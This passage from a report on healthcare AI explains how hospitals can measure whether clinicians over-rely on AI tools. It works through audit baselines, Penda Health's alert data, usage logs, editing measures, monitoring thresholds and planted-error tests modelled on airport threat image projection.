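The guidance also gives an illustrative example of how an audit could trigger action. If disagreement between the tool and staff on pneumothorax rose from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, the department could review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understood the cause. The College leaves real thresholds to each department but names a rise in disagreement and a fall in sensitivity as possible triggers. When radiologists start to defer to the tool, disagreement falls and measured sensitivity rises, so neither condition would be met.

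A fall in disagreement should therefore prompt a review too, though it doesn't prove over-reliance. A better version of the tool or a run of easier cases would have the same effect. A hospital should also hope for some fall when a tool goes live, since radiologists can now accept correct flags on cases they would have missed.

A shadow-mode baseline helps a department work out how large a fall is reasonable. Suppose it audits 1,000 X-rays in shadow mode and another 1,000 after the tool goes live. Each set contains 100 pneumothoraces (more than most departments would see). In each set, the tool flags 80 of them and raises 14 false alarms, all of which radiologists reject.

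| Per 1,000 X-rays | Shadow mode | Live, readers keep checking | Live, readers defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags on cases readers did not report | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool's misses that readers caught | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| False alarms that readers rejected | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Total disagreements | 40 (4.0%) | 30 (3.0%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Measured sensitivity of the tool | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Pneumothoraces reported by readers | 86 | 96 | 84 |

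If radiologists use the tool well, disagreement should fall from 4% to 3%, because they would now agree with it on the 10 cases that only the tool found. The other 30 disagreements in shadow mode were the tool's errors. Radiologists should still disagree with those, so a fall well below 3% needs an explanation.

In the last column, the tool gets its best audit score, but radiologists report fewer pneumothoraces than they did without it (84 instead of 86). That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The fall from 16 to 4 in the number of the tool's misses that readers caught is much less likely to be chance, so a department should track that count separately, not just as part of a total. It should also track rejected false alarms separately. If the deferring radiologists also accepted 7 of the 14 false alarms, disagreement would fall further, to 1.1%, and the tool's positive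 predictive value would appear to rise from 85% to 93%.

The baseline is valid only while the tool, the patients and the readers stay roughly the same. A software update may change how many errors there are to catch, and the department would then need a new baseline.

According to the College, a department that only wants to detect change over time may not need to establish the truth in every case, provided it uses the same method consistently. This approach can detect changes in the tool if radiologists' behaviour stays the same. But when their reports are the reference standard, a change in how carefully they read alters the method, even if the auditors follow the same steps.

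### Reviewing the cases where everyone agrees

To find errors that the tool and the radiologist share, the department has to review cases where they agree. It can take a random sample of these cases and ask another radiologist to read the images without seeing the tool's output or the signed report.

Re-reading a random sample of X-rays on which the tool and the report agree is slow because shared errors are rare. In the deferring department, the tool and the report agree that 902 X-rays show no pneumothorax, but 16 of these do show one. A random sample of 100 would contain fewer than two of the 16 on average and would have about a 15% chance of containing none. A sample of 300 would contain about five, compared with one or two if radiologists were still checking carefully. At two minutes per image, 300 readings would take a radiologist ten hours.

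A faster method is to start with patients whose later care revealed the problem. The department could list everyone who had a chest drain for a pneumothorax and look for an earlier X-ray that both the tool and the radiologist had marked as clear. This finds more errors per hour of review and relies less on the original report. But it leaves out patients who recovered without treatment, so it can't give an overall error rate. A department might use this method every month and the random sample once or twice a year.

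### Penda Health's "left in red" rate

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used a measure based on first and final decisions in routine care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. The authors come from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so it had an interest in a good result.

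AI Consult runs whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications. It returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. A red response appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. She can then leave her decision as it is or change it, and the tool checks it again if she does. The "left in red" rate is the share of visits in which the last response in any category was red.

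Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the rest, it ran in shadow mode, with its output hidden, so Penda could calculate how many of their visits would have ended with a red warning. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians with the tool were evidently not seeing most of the warnings, not reading them, or disagreeing with them.

Penda's managers thought the red alerts were generally good and tried to get clinicians to act on them. They sent each clinician her own rate and told her which tenth of her peers she was in. Colleagues gave weekly coaching, and managers recognised those who used the tool well. Penda had also made the tool faster after finding that its responses arrived too late. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell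 from the study how much of the fall came from the feedback.

The comparison with shadow mode is good evidence that clinicians responded to the warnings, and patients probably benefited. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In a later randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient encounters, a panel of Kenyan family physicians also judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Treatment failures fell by 23%, but they were too rare for the difference to be statistically significant.

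However, a low "left in red" rate can hide over-reliance. Suppose two clinicians each see 100 patients and each get ten red alerts, eight right and two wrong. The first changes her plan after all ten alerts, and the tool then returns green each time. The second changes her plan after the eight correct alerts and keeps it after the two wrong ones. The first has a rate of 0% and the second has a rate of 2%, so Penda's feedback would have ranked the first clinician higher even though she followed two wrong alerts.

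This is a realistic concern because some red alerts were probably wrong. Physicians who rated a sample of visits for Korom and colleagues found no significant treatment error in 32% of those left in red for treatment. Some of the clinicians in those visits may have been right to ignore the warning. One clinician complained in a survey that the tool rated her injections red even after she had documented that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

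The rate also leaves out mistakes that the tool does not detect. The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, and diagnostic errors in 21% of those where its last response on diagnosis was green. Taking green as an all-clear would therefore be unsafe, but these figures don't measure how many people did so, because they include clinicians who could not see the tool's responses. The percentages are uncertain, since two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

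Three of the seven patient safety reports from the group with the tool involved problems it had failed to flag, including a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. Penda found no report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. But no one can tell from a report whether a clinician would have looked up the drug herself if she hadn't expected the tool to warn her.

Clinicians may also learn to write notes that the tool is less likely to flag. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes, but better notes could account for part of the fall, because the tool reads only what the clinician types. The researchers also had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors,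 compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, might explain the difference.

Penda has much of what it needs to measure over-reliance. Clinicians write a diagnosis or treatment before the tool comments on it, and the system stores the tool's response and the final notes. Penda could sample the decisions that clinicians changed after a red alert and ask physicians which version was better, without telling them which came first. It could also sample visits that were green throughout to look for errors that both the clinician and the tool missed.

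The main difficulty would be finding enough wrong advice. Penda's reviewers audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool. They could assess 99 and judged none of the advice harmful. They found many cases in which clinicians had ignored good advice (under-reliance), but they could learn little about how clinicians respond to bad advice. If 1% of responses were wrong, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 to find 50, which is a strong practical reason to plant errors instead of waiting for them.

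## What usage records can reveal about checking

A hospital can look for missing checks without waiting for the tool to make a mistake, because its imaging and patient-record software already logs who opened, changed or signed what, and when. If a doctor signs a 400-word discharge summary ten seconds after first opening it, she can't have read it all, because that would take about a minute and a half at 250 words a minute.

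Logs are less reliable evidence that a check did happen. A doctor who leaves the summary open for two minutes may have read it closely or answered the phone. Most suspicious traces also have innocent explanations, so a hospital should treat them as reasons to look further.

| Form of unintended reliance | Trace it should leave | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A triage flag read as a diagnosis | Treatment starts before a radiologist opens the scan | The treating doctor read the full scan herself | See whether she opened the full images or only the preview |
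| Silence read as an all-clear | Radiologists spend less time on unflagged scans than before launch | The unflagged scans are now mostly simple ones | Compare reading times for similar scans, and re-read a sample |
| A colleague drops an earlier check | Radiographers phone about fewer bleeds | The radiologist opened the scan before they could call | Count calls about bleeds the tool did not flag |
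| Use on untested patients | Staff open results for patients outside the tool's age range | They looked but did not act on the result | See whether the patient's treatment or place in the queue changed |
| A recommendation treated as an order | The standard treatment follows nearly every alert, with no assessment recorded in between | The nurse assessed the patient and wrote it up later | Ask the nurse, and review patients for whom the treatment was risky |
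| A draft treated as a finished record | Doctors sign long drafts within seconds and without changes | The doctor had already read the draft on her phone | Compare the signed text with the source |
| A general chatbot used for clinical decisions | Night staff phone the pharmacist less often | A new dosing guide answers the same questions | Ask staff in confidence |

### Time before signing

Hospitals can easily collect the time staff take to sign an AI output, but what it shows depends on when timing starts. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* covers clinicians who tried an AI scribe, software that drafts a note from a recording of the consultation. Their median time to close a visit's record fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3, while it rose slightly for clinicians without the scribe. The fall could have happened even if clinicians read every word, because the draft was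 ready sooner. A measure in hours also can't distinguish a ten-second reading from a two-minute one, so a hospital that wants to measure checking should start timing when the clinician opens the draft.

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, used a finer measure in 14 US emergency departments. They measured editing time from the first keystroke or cursor placement in a draft until signature, excluding any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. Clinicians spent about as long editing AI-drafted notes as their ordinary ones. The median difference was 0.17 minutes, with a confidence interval from one minute less to about a minute and a half more.

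This is mildly reassuring, but the measure can miss careful reading. A doctor who reads for 90 seconds without touching the mouse counts as idle. The researchers also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, because they considered that implausible. That may be sensible in a study of efficiency, but a hospital looking for unread drafts should check those notes first.

For tools that summarise a patient's record, the hospital can measure how long clinicians spend in the rest of the chart. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, the average fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds after 17 clinicians received such a tool, but the change was not statistically significant. The time fell for 11 clinicians and rose for six. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because the summary is meant to reduce reading. The hospital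 would have to check whether clinicians had skipped repetitive notes or important ones.

### Whether staff opened the evidence

An imaging system can record whether a stroke doctor opened the full scan or only the preview on her phone. Some scribes keep similar evidence. Abridge, the scribe in the emergency department study, lets a doctor select any passage in a note and see the matching part of the transcript, according to *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026).

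A doctor who never opens the transcript may still have checked the note against her memory of what the patient said. Her memory is much less useful for checking an AI summary of 500 notes that other people wrote. If she signs the summary without opening any of those notes during her shift, she has probably trusted its account of the patient's history without checking it.

The order of events can also be informative. If a radiologist writes her impression before opening the tool's result, the hospital can compare that impression with her final report. Many tools are designed to show their result first, so seeing it first is not a failure to check. The hospital also needs to compare its systems' clocks before drawing conclusions. If the phone app's clock runs two minutes ahead of the imaging system's, the records could show a doctor making a treatment decision before opening a scan when she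 had opened the scan first.

Eye tracking can show where on an image someone looked, which even an accurate log can't. In the small breast-screening study described earlier, wrong prompts changed how readers' eyes moved over the images. But eye tracking needs special equipment, and readers know they are being recorded, so it suits an occasional study better than daily monitoring.

### How much of a draft staff change

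Editing is usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of letters or words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Suppose a 300-word draft prescribes "morphine 10 mg" and the doctor changes it to "morphine 1 mg". Counted in words, the edit distance is 1, or 0.3% of the draft. If another doctor leaves the dose alone but replaces a 60-word paragraph about the patient's journey to hospital with 60 new words, the distance is 60, or 20%. The second doctor seems to have checked the draft far more carefully, despite missing the overdose that the first doctor corrected.

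Short corrections of this kind occur in practice. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 AI-drafted notes. In one, a clinician changed a dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg", an edit distance of two words. Clinicians edited medication information in 27% of the passages and information about tests, procedures or their orders in 40%. The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so these figures don't show how often errors went uncorrected.

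In *Editing with AI* (2025), by contrast, doctors correcting AI answers to patients' questions mostly deleted redundant detail (63 times) or added missing information (43 times). They corrected wrong or ambiguous content 27 times. A hospital would therefore learn more by counting changes to drugs, doses and diagnoses separately. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes using an LLM to sort a clinician's changes by their apparent reason, such as a factual error or an omission. The LLM infers the reason from the text, so people should check a sample of its labels.

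Published figures on AI-drafted messages show why "used the draft" is a poor measure on its own. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 Dutch clinicians sent 919 messages and started 58% of them from the AI draft. Only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all the messages, used more than a tenth of the suggested text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports use rates of 12% to 20% in three US pilots. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Use in that pilot later rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians by then, so the rise doesn't show that the physicians had come to depend on the tool.

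Clinicians keep much more of the notes that AI scribes draft. In a pilot at UC Davis Health, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

The physicians may have checked those unedited notes and found nothing to change. They also rated 356 drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them, so they could have checked every draft and still left far more than 14.9% unedited. However, they were judging notes from their own clinics and may have missed the same errors when rating as when editing. *One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of three commercial scribes in which between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on the standard applied.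 AI models confirmed the failures, so that range is uncertain. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes over time, which is more useful than treating any single percentage as safe.

Doctors can also edit a note heavily without improving it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulation in which primary care physicians reviewed notes and patient messages drafted by an AI system. They edited often, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. But *For the record*, a review of voice technology, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

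### Editing after months of use

If doctors grow complacent, they should change less of each draft over time. Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 physicians in a US health network that introduced the AI scribe Abridge. Compared with a physician's first month of access, the share of AI text accepted without changes was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve. They describe the overall pattern as "deepening reliance" and see it as a sign that doctors and the scribe were working together better.

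The raw figures don't fit a fall in editing of that size, because they show physicians accepting about 80–90% of the text throughout. Among primary care physicians, the estimated rise in acceptance was 30.5 percentage points, which is impossible if they were already accepting more than 80% in the first month. The estimates probably count months in which a physician did not use the scribe as zero acceptance. If so, part of the rise comes from physicians starting to use it, and the study can't show how much less existing users edited.

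A hospital could avoid this problem by following the same doctors over the months they used the tool and noting each software update. Less editing after an update may just mean the drafts have improved. Doctors may also learn to say aloud what they want in the note, which would reduce editing without making them less careful.

### Comparing staff, shifts and patients

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten auditors at Headway, a US mental health network, who rated therapists' notes against a checklist. After an AI tool began showing them its ratings, the average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but individual auditors' changes ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The largest shifts came on items where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. Review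 time fell by 8%. Without a reference standard, nobody can tell whether the auditors were deferring to the tool or noticing things they used to miss.

Clinicians differ so much in how they edit that each should be compared first with their own earlier behaviour. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 28 of 207 clinicians made far larger changes than the rest, probably because they were restructuring whole drafts. Editing also varies by specialty. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose work involved more complex reasoning, and closer scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers, spent more effort on corrections. Some used the tool only for the sections they considered reliable.

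Comparing records by hour can show how workload affects checking. If doctors sign 5% of draft notes within seconds by day and 20% at night, they may be too busy to check at night, or night notes may be shorter. Comparing notes of similar length would help distinguish these explanations. Breaking use down by role and patient group can show whether nurses have started using a tool meant for specialists, or whether staff are opening its results for children.

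### Phone calls that stop

In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case, the tool's own log would contain almost no record of the child, because the tool never analysed the scan. The evidence would be that the radiographer didn't make a phone call.

A department can only find missing calls if it knows how many to expect. Suppose radiographers called the radiologist for 40 of 50 confirmed bleeds before launch and for 15 of 50 afterwards. Some of the fall may be harmless, because the tool moved the scan up the list and the radiologist opened it before anyone could call. That explanation doesn't apply to bleeds the tool missed or never analysed, so the department should count those separately. If radiographers used to call for about 80% of such bleeds and now call for about 30%, patients have lost a safeguard.

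The department has to start counting radiographers' urgent alerts to radiologists before the tool goes live, to have a baseline. A switchboard may record that a radiographer called a radiologist but not why, so the department may need to add a tick-box for urgent calls to the worklist. Where radiographers can mark a scan as urgent in the system, those marks are easier to count than calls.

### A monitoring rule, step by step

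Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to draft discharge summaries and decides to count "quick signatures". A signature is quick if the doctor signs a draft of at least 200 words within 20 seconds of opening it, without having opened any of the patient's other notes on that shift.

The hospital's baseline is 1,000 summaries from the second and third months after launch, once doctors have learned how the tool works. Some doctors may already have stopped reading by then, so the baseline is a starting point, not a safe level. The hospital then compares departments and workloads in month six.

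| | Baseline | Month six | Highest count without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical wards, ordinary shifts | 16 of 400 (4%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | 22 |
| Medical wards, busy shifts | 14 of 100 (14%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 42 |
| Surgical wards, ordinary shifts | 16 of 400 (4%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 27 |
| Surgical wards, busy shifts | 14 of 100 (14%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 24 |
| All | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 82 |

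The alert limit allows for chance. If p is the baseline rate and n is the number of summaries in the new period,

limit = n × p + 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p)).

For busy surgical shifts this is 14 + 3 × √12.04, or about 24, and the count of 35 is well above it. The medical wards' overall rate rose from 6% to 8% only because they had more busy shifts. Their doctors behaved as before on each kind of shift, though managers might still want to address the workload.

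Using three standard deviations keeps false alarms rare. With two, a hospital checking four groups every month could expect about one false alarm a year (48 checks × 2.3%). The formula assumes that signatures are independent, but one doctor may sign dozens, so real counts will vary more than it predicts.

An alert should lead to human review. A reviewer is given the 35 quickly signed summaries and 35 others from the same busy surgical shifts, but isn't told which are which. She compares the original drafts and the signed versions with the patients' charts. Suppose each set of drafts contained 12 errors, and 10 survived in the quickly signed summaries and 2 in the others. The over-reliance rates are then 83% and 17%, and the hospital has good reason to act. If the quickly signed drafts had contained no errors, the review could not show whether the doctors would have caught one.

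This review is possible only if the hospital keeps the original drafts. Reviewing notes from AI scribes also requires the recording or transcript. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps those for 30 days, so a quarterly review there would come too late for most notes.

Some hospitals are starting to automate this kind of monitoring. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* describes a pilot that displayed measurements within 20 seconds of an AI output, while radiologists reviewed cases at regular intervals. It reports that clinicians at one site showed more automation bias than those elsewhere. But the author runs the company that built the system, and the paper doesn't define the bias or give figures for it. It is therefore better evidence that live monitoring is feasible than that it measures reliance correctly.

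### What people can add

Logs rarely show why people behave as they do. One clinician in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* described shortening AI notes that contained more detail than needed. In an edit log alone, those deletions might look like corrections of errors. Interviews can also reveal habits that nobody thought to log. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 19 people involved in cancer care or medical AI. The negative effects raised in the interviews included over-reliance and less critical review of AI results, but so few interviews can't show how common either is.

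An interviewer will probably learn more by asking a radiographer what she did the last time she saw a bleed than by asking whether she relies too much on the tool. The radiographer may not think of leaving the alert to the software as reliance.

Incident reports can record a sequence of events missing from the logs, such as a radiographer seeing a bleed, expecting the tool to flag it and deciding not to call. The report form should ask what staff expected the tool to do, because a question about wrong outputs would miss this case. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often reliance causes problems. It may rise because staff have learned to recognise these problems, or fall because staff are too busy to fill in forms.

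*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust, 41 of them using people's own ratings. Such ratings can stay the same while behaviour changes. A doctor might rate her trust in a summariser at four out of five in both January and July, even though she has stopped opening the source notes in between. Her opinion of the tool hasn't changed, but she has become busier or has got used to signing without checking. If staff give high scores from the start, as most physicians did in the simulation of drafted messages, the scores also have little room to rise.

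Survey results can also change because different people answer. In the emergency department study, Kashiouris and colleagues asked 329 clinicians about their workload and received 25 responses before the scribe was introduced and 15 afterwards, mostly from different people. Reported workload fell by 40 points on a 100-point scale, but responses from so few volunteers are weak evidence about the other clinicians.

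### Surveillance and gaming

Staff have good reason to worry about this kind of logging. Records that show whether a doctor opened a scan can also show how long she spent away from her desk, and a manager might use them to set productivity targets or discipline someone. Staff who expect that may ask their questions on private phones instead. Logging can also make a staffing problem look like carelessness. On the surgical wards in the example, the rate of quick signatures rose only on busy shifts, so blaming individual doctors would miss the likely cause.

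A hospital can reduce these risks by agreeing the purpose of monitoring with staff before it starts, collecting only the events the rule needs, deleting them on a fixed date and not using them in decisions about pay or performance. Managers should normally see results for groups, not named people. However, group results can hide one person's failure to check. If one doctor in a group of 20 signs all her summaries unread and everyone signs the same number, she raises the group's rate of unread signing by only about five percentage points. Someone responsible for patient safety therefore needs permission to look at individual records after an alert, under rules that staff have seen in advance.

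Staff may also game the measure. Once doctors know that signing within 20 seconds counts against them, some will wait slightly longer. They can also open a source note and close it without reading it, or change a harmless word so that the draft no longer counts as unedited. A hospital can look for a cluster of signatures just above the limit. Keeping the limit secret would make the monitoring feel more like surveillance, so it would be better to explain what the hospital logs. It would also help to avoid setting targets for these measures and to keep reviewing a random sample of signed notes, including those that triggered no alert, because reviewers can still find the errors in a note when the doctor has gamed the measure.

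## Testing whether staff catch the tool's mistakes

A review of quickly signed summaries can measure over-reliance only if some of the drafts contain errors, and a good tool makes few. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a clinician who handles 25 cases a month gets one wrong output every two months and would need five years to see 30. A department of 20 such clinicians gets ten wrong outputs a month, but finding them requires checking all 500 cases against a reference standard.

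A hospital can find out sooner whether staff catch the tool's mistakes by introducing errors deliberately. It has good reason to do so, because the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to an article in BMJ Future Health (2026). That article, AHRQ and *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) all question whether clinicians reliably catch the errors.

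### How airports do it

Airport security staff X-ray thousands of bags and almost never see a real bomb, so airports can't learn much from natural errors either. Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, she checks the X-ray again without the fake item, in case the bag also contains a real one. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

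*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed almost 1.2 million projected items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' threat image projection (TIP) scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. But the TIP scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones.

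One likely reason is that some of the fake images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images, and the ratings implied that 34% of the airport's images were unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not put it. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. TIP scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether the screeners had become better at detecting threats or had learned to recognise the images.

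TIP is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats screeners miss. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without TIP, so their study can't show whether TIP makes screeners more careful. The scores also ignored false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have scored 100%.

The X-ray machines at this airport had no automated explosive detection, so TIP tested whether screeners could find a threat, not whether they would overrule a machine that had cleared the bag. To measure over-reliance, a hospital has to test whether staff will overrule the tool, by showing them a wrong output on a case where the hospital knows the right answer.

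### Planted errors in a simulation

A training copy of the hospital's software is the safest place to test staff. The hospital loads old cases with confirmed diagnoses, makes the tool's output wrong on some of them, and asks staff to work through the list at their normal speed. The over-reliance rate is how often they accept the wrong outputs. The Royal College of Radiologists already recommends that staff practise overriding wrong results away from patients in training, so a department could measure this rate in the same session.

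Staff in a simulation know that someone is assessing them, and they usually meet more errors than they would at work. In an experiment reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors* (2014), researchers gave 103 community pharmacists 25 minutes to check 50 medicines against prescriptions, without telling them that five contained errors. Only 36 found all five, and 49 missed one. The other 18 must have missed at least two each, so the group missed between 17% and 27% of the errors. This is worrying because one item in ten was wrong, which should have put the pharmacists on their guard. Even a good result would have been only mildly reassuring under those conditions.

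Simulation can also detect unintended reliance when the tool produces no wrong output. A department could run a drill in which a radiographer scans several simulated patients, including a child with an obvious bleed, while a triage tool appears to be working normally. If the radiographer doesn't phone the radiologist about the child, the department has found the habit described in the Royal College's hypothetical case. Changing the tool's outputs would not reveal this habit, because the tool never analyses children's scans.

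### Known cases on the real worklist

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of the breast screening service. They gave each one an invented name and record number and made sure that none could produce an official report. The 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report then learned that the patient was fictitious.

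The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

A hospital could adapt this method to test how much staff rely on an AI tool. It would run the tool on an archive of confirmed cases, pick out those the tool gets wrong, and add them to the worklist with the tool's output attached. Because the tool really makes these mistakes, the hospital wouldn't have to fake any outputs, which avoids the problem of the gun on the purse.

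A missed cancer in such a test doesn't prove over-reliance, because some cancers are hard to see with or without a tool. The mammograms in Boston carried marks from older detection software, but the published results don't show how many misses those marks contributed to. A hospital could separate the tool's effect from the difficulty of the cases by randomly showing the tool's output on half of the test cases and hiding it on the rest. If radiologists missed 40% of the cancers with the wrong output and 25% without it, the output would account for about 15 percentage points of the 40% miss rate.

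Fictitious patients also need believable records. Nearly half of the Boston cases came with earlier mammograms for comparison. A radiologist who phones the patient's doctor will find out that the patient doesn't exist, so the method suits screening better than emergency work.

*Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (2013) describes a larger test with invented patients, carried out in 57 pharmacies. The medication records of the three patients contained 40 prescribing errors in all. The study distinguished between detecting an error and handling it correctly. A hospital should do the same when it tests staff who use an AI tool, because a doctor who notices a wrong dose but leaves it for somebody else to correct has not protected the patient.

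### Planted errors with a safety catch

A hospital can test whether staff check the tool's drafts by planting errors in live work. Suppose the software changes "1 mg" to "10 mg" in a draft discharge summary. If the doctor corrects the dose, the system records that she caught the error. If she tries to sign without correcting it, the system blocks the signature, shows her the planted error, restores the original draft and prompts her to review it again. In both cases, the altered dose never enters the patient's record.

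Planting errors in the tool's output measures what doctors do on a normal shift, with their own patients and usual interruptions. Realistic errors are also easy to create. A changed number in a drafted summary looks exactly like a real error, whereas CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cautions that other fields may not yet be able to produce planted images that look real enough.

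The choice of planted errors largely determines the miss rate. A department could get almost 0% by planting absurd doses, or almost 100% by removing one allergy from a four-page summary. It should plant the kinds of error that earlier audits found, in roughly the same proportions, and use the same mix each time it repeats the test.

The safety catch can also give staff false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no fake item is present. Similarly, a doctor who has seen the system stop three bad signatures may come to expect it to stop all of them. The system can stop only the errors it planted, and the message that reveals a planted error should make this clear.

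### Recording the clinician's answer first

A hospital can avoid planting errors by hiding the tool's output until the clinician has entered her own answer. She then sees the output and gives a final answer. The hospital can then calculate the relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance described earlier.

The method is slow with natural errors because it can use only those where the clinician's first answer was right. If the tool is wrong on 2% of cases and the clinician's first answer is right on 70% of those, only 1.4% of cases can show whether she abandons a right answer. A department with 500 cases a month would get seven usable cases a month and would need nearly a year to collect 80. Combining the method with known cases on the worklist would be much quicker.

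Asking clinicians for a first answer before they see the tool's reduces deference, as described earlier, but it may also lead them to rush that answer because they know they can change it. A hospital could look for both effects by asking for first answers on a random tenth of cases and comparing the accuracy of final answers in those cases with the rest. The method doesn't suit drafted messages, because a doctor who has already written her own reply has no use for the draft.

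### Why a test with many errors flatters staff

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage searches, reports lower detection when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do. Searchers look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one.

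Radiologists seem to be affected too. Nine months after the clinical part of their study, Evans and colleagues had six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

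If staff miss rare AI errors more often than common ones, as readers do with cancers, a simulation full of errors could lead a hospital to badly underestimate how many get past staff. The department with 500 cases a month can expect about 120 wrong outputs a year. If staff missed 12% of errors in the simulation, the department would expect about 14 of those outputs to get past them, but if the real miss rate were 30%, about 36 would. None of these studies tested rare AI errors, but the volunteers in the flight simulation also missed more faults when the automation was consistent.

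A live test can keep errors rare. The Boston test cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Evans and colleagues considered this change too small to affect the readers. If the department planted ten errors a month among its 500 cases, its error rate would rise from 2% to about 4%.

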